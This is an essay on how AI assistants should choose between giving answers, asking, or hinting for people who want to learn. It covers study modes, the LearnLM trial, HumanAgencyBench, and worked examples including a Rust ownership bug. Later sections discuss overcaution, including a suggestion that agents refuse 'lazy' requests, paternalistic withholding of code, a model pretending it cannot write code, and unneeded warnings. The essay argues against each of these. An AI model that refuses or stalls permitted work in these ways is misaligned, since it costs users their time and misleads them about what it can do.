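| Mode | What it does in place of simply answering | How the user leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's study mode | Asks about the learner's level, gives hints and guiding questions, then checks understanding with short quizzes | Switches it off, even in the middle of a conversation |
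| Claude's learning mode | Asks questions such as how the learner would approach the problem. In Claude Code, the coding agent, it leaves marked pieces of the program for the learner to write | Chooses a different style |
| Gemini's Guided Learning | Breaks the problem into steps, with questions, diagrams and quizzes | Deselects it, or opens an ordinary chat |

All three have to be switched on and are easy to leave, so they mostly help people who already want to learn but would otherwise drift into copying. The Claude Code version is a compromise in which the agent does most of the work and the learner still has to write some code. Similar practice seems to have protected learning among the children Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied, but a lot depends on which pieces the agent leaves to the learner. For example, writing the code that decides who may see a member's record teaches more than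 setting the colour of a button.

In 2025 Google and Eedi, a British company that tutors pupils in maths, ran a small randomised trial of LearnLM, the teaching-focused models behind Guided Learning, with 165 secondary-school pupils. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and approved about three-quarters with little or no editing. Pupils who got these messages later solved 66% of problems on a new topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had chatted with human tutors alone. That is a good result for a cheap tutor, but the trial can't show what a teenager gains by switching on Guided Learning at home, because tutors supervised LearnLM throughout and the trial didn't compare it with an ordinary chatbot.

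The earlier experiments with tutors that withheld answers are closer to that question, but their results differ. The Turkish tutor prevented a loss, while Bassner's made no difference to learning. So a mode that withholds answers won't necessarily teach people more, though it may well do so for those who would otherwise paste in answers.

### What models do if nobody says anything

In most of these experiments, an ordinary model gave people the whole answer when they asked for it. Researchers can separately test whether a newer model does better when someone has said they want to learn.

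HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models encourage learning, as one of six aspects of supporting people's agency. They had models write simulated requests and grade the replies. Support for agency was low to moderate overall, varied a lot between companies, and didn't consistently rise as models became more capable. The models they tested are now old, but the finding about capability still suggests that companies have to train for this behaviour and can't expect it to improve just because models become more capable.

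Companies can run such tests themselves. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. A good test for learners would send a model the same request several times, with and without a remark such as "I have an exam on this in May", and check whether the reply changes appropriately. It would also need to include people who want only the result, because otherwise a model that gave everyone hints would get full marks.

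### Deliver, ask or hint

A model that has to guess what someone wants can give the answer to a person who wanted to learn, or withhold it from a person who wanted the job done. Asking avoids both mistakes, but everyone then has to send an extra message.

Suppose that giving the answer to someone who wants to learn does 10 points of harm, starting with a hint for someone who only wants the result does 4, and asking which they want does 1. If *p* is the chance that the person wants to learn, the expected harm is 10*p* for giving the answer, 4(1 − *p*) for starting with a hint, and 1 for asking. These numbers are invented, as are the values of *p* below.

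| Request | Chance the person wants to learn | Deliver | Hint first | Ask | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Deliver |
| Loop from a homework sheet | 0.6 | 6 | 1.6 | 1 | Ask |
| Bug from someone learning Rust | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 1 | Hint first |

With these numbers, asking is best when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.75. If asking lost 3 points, it would never be best. This matters for coding agents, because someone who starts one in the evening may find in the morning that it stopped after a minute to ask whether they would like to write the code themselves. An agent running unattended should do the work and leave a note.

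The calculation leaves out some useful replies. A model can give the answer and offer in one line to explain it, which takes the engineer almost no time to read. If it asks a question first, it can include a hint in the same message so that a learner can start right away.

### The letter to the landlord

Suppose a tenant asks for a Spanish translation of "The boiler has been broken since Monday. Could you send someone to fix it?" The model should give the translation: "Buenos días: La caldera está estropeada desde el lunes. ¿Podría enviar a alguien para arreglarla?" It could then add one line explaining that the letter addresses the landlord formally and that Monday is the only detail to check.

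When a tenant asks a model to translate a letter to their landlord into Spanish, a poor reply asks the tenant to try the first sentence alone, or follows the letter with four paragraphs on Spanish verbs. A bare translation that addresses the landlord with the informal "tú" is also poor, since the tenant can't see the problem.

If the tenant has said they are studying Spanish, the model should still write the letter first, because they have no heating. It can then offer to correct the next one if the tenant drafts it. If the tenant sends their own draft and asks for corrections, the model should correct the mistakes and leave the rest of their wording alone.

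Suppose the letter adds that the tenant will stop paying rent until the boiler works. The model should still translate it, but it should also recommend that someone who knows Spanish tenancy law read it before the tenant sends it. Withholding rent could put the tenant in the wrong, and the letter could later be used as evidence. The model should give this advice whether or not the tenant wants to learn Spanish.

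### The homework loop

If a user pastes in only "Exercise 4: use a for loop to add up the even numbers from 1 to n", a model could reasonably reply, "Do you want the finished code, or help writing it? If you'd like to try, start with a total of 0 and think about how to tell whether a number is even." A student can then start right away, and a teacher checking the exercise can ask for the code.

The line `sum(range(2, n + 1, 2))` would be a poor reply. It gives the right total, and an experienced programmer might be glad of it, but it misses the point of the exercise because it has no for loop. Refusing to help with homework is also a poor reply, since the model can't know the course's rules. So is asking a long series of questions that starts with what the student thinks a loop is.

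Say the student chooses to try, and for n = 10 the program gives 20 when it should give 30. The likely cause is `range(1, n)`, which in Python stops at 9. The model could suggest printing each number the loop visits. The student will see that 10 is missing and will probably remember why. They can use the same method on other bugs.

If the student says they just want the code, the model should write it, simply enough for a beginner to follow. It could mention once that this kind of loop often comes up in exams. But if the student says they are sitting an exam and may not use AI, the model should decline and say why.

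### The Rust bug

Rust is a programming language whose compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many mistakes in handling memory. Someone writes that they are learning Rust and can't see why this doesn't work:

```
fn greet(person: String) {
    println!("Hello, {}", person);
}

fn main() {
    let name = String::from("Ana");
    greet(name);
    println!("Goodbye, {}", name);
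}
```

In Rust, each piece of text like this has one owner at a time. Calling `greet(name)` transfers ownership of the text to the function, so the compiler rejects the last line, which uses text that `main` no longer owns.

The quickest fix is to write `greet(name.clone())`, which gives the function a copy. This makes the program work but teaches the learner only that adding `.clone()` makes errors go away. They will go on making copies without understanding ownership, which beginners often find the hardest part of Rust.

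A better reply points to the relevant line and concept but leaves the fix to the learner: "After `greet(name)`, what owns the text? Look up borrowing, which lets a function read a value without taking ownership of it." The learner can then change the function to accept `&str`, a reference to some text, and call it with `greet(&name)`.

The model shouldn't withhold the solution for long. If the learner's next attempt also fails, or they say they have been stuck all evening, it should explain the error and show the corrected code. It could then suggest a similar small program for them to write without looking at that code.

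If someone says they are learning Rust but have to fix a broken website tonight, the model should give the fix first and put an explanation below it for them to read the next day.

### Recommending a check

Someone who wants to learn and someone who only wants the result need the same advice about checking it. The model should recommend that a programmer review a gym's member website, even if the owner never asks, but it needn't recommend this for a script that renames holiday photos.

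A vague warning that AI can make mistakes does little good because it comes with every answer. The model should name the risk and the person who can check it, for example, "Before members use this, a programmer should confirm that one member can't open another's page." Askell and Carlsmith rightly count unnecessary warnings as a fault, because people who see one on every holiday script will skip the one about the members' records.

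### Harm from always delivering

If models always do the task they are given, many people will end up with less skill than they wanted. They will have chosen this outcome one request at a time, often knowing it was bad for them, as Poulidis's chess students did. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can affect how a whole generation practises, even if each reply is harmless. Askell and Carlsmith write that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment", and they don't want Claude to be like that.

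Balepur and colleagues suggest that coding agents should discourage low-effort requests, perhaps by refusing "lazy" ones. In their study, students who copied and pasted their prompts understood less of their code, but they chose to work that way, so refusals might only annoy them. It also doesn't matter if a gym owner puts little effort into a request. Students understood their programs better when the agent wrote simpler code, so a model could instead write simple code for everyone by default. People who want to learn might then learn a bit more, and nobody would have to wait for the answer.

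Most of the evidence of harm comes from pupils and students, who have teachers and exams. Their schools can set up a tool that gives hints and that pupils can't switch off at school. Schools already decide a great deal for twelve-year-olds, so imposing such a tool on them needs less justification than a company imposing one on adults. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also allowed the company to vary some rules with a user's age.

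### Harm from holding back

Amanda Askell, the main author of Claude's constitution, describes the ideal as "people looking out for us without being paternalistic" (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good, so a learning mode that the learner switched on isn't paternalistic, and neither is offering a hint along with the code. Refusing to give an adult the code because they ought to learn is clearly paternalistic, and it is worse if the model pretends that it can't write it.

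Holding back help also takes people's time. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with the limited chatbot sent about twice as many requests during the first task as students with the agent. Someone who wanted to learn might find the extra time worthwhile, but a biologist who needs a chart for a meeting would not.

A small inconvenience can change how people use a chatbot without stopping them from using it, as the block on pasting did in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment. Most people probably don't switch chatbots over one extra sentence, but they would if every request turned into a lesson, because another chatbot can give them the answer within a minute and may not offer to explain it.

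A model should normally give people what they ask for, and it should believe them when they say they want to learn. People who would like to learn but never say so are the hardest to serve. Adding a line that offers a hint may do little for them, since written advice alone has a mixed record.

AI companies could test whether users learn more when the model starts with a hint or with the answer. They could ask users who are taking a course to join an experiment, randomly vary which one the model starts with, and test everyone a month later without AI. They would also learn how many people left for another chatbot, which matters to them commercially.
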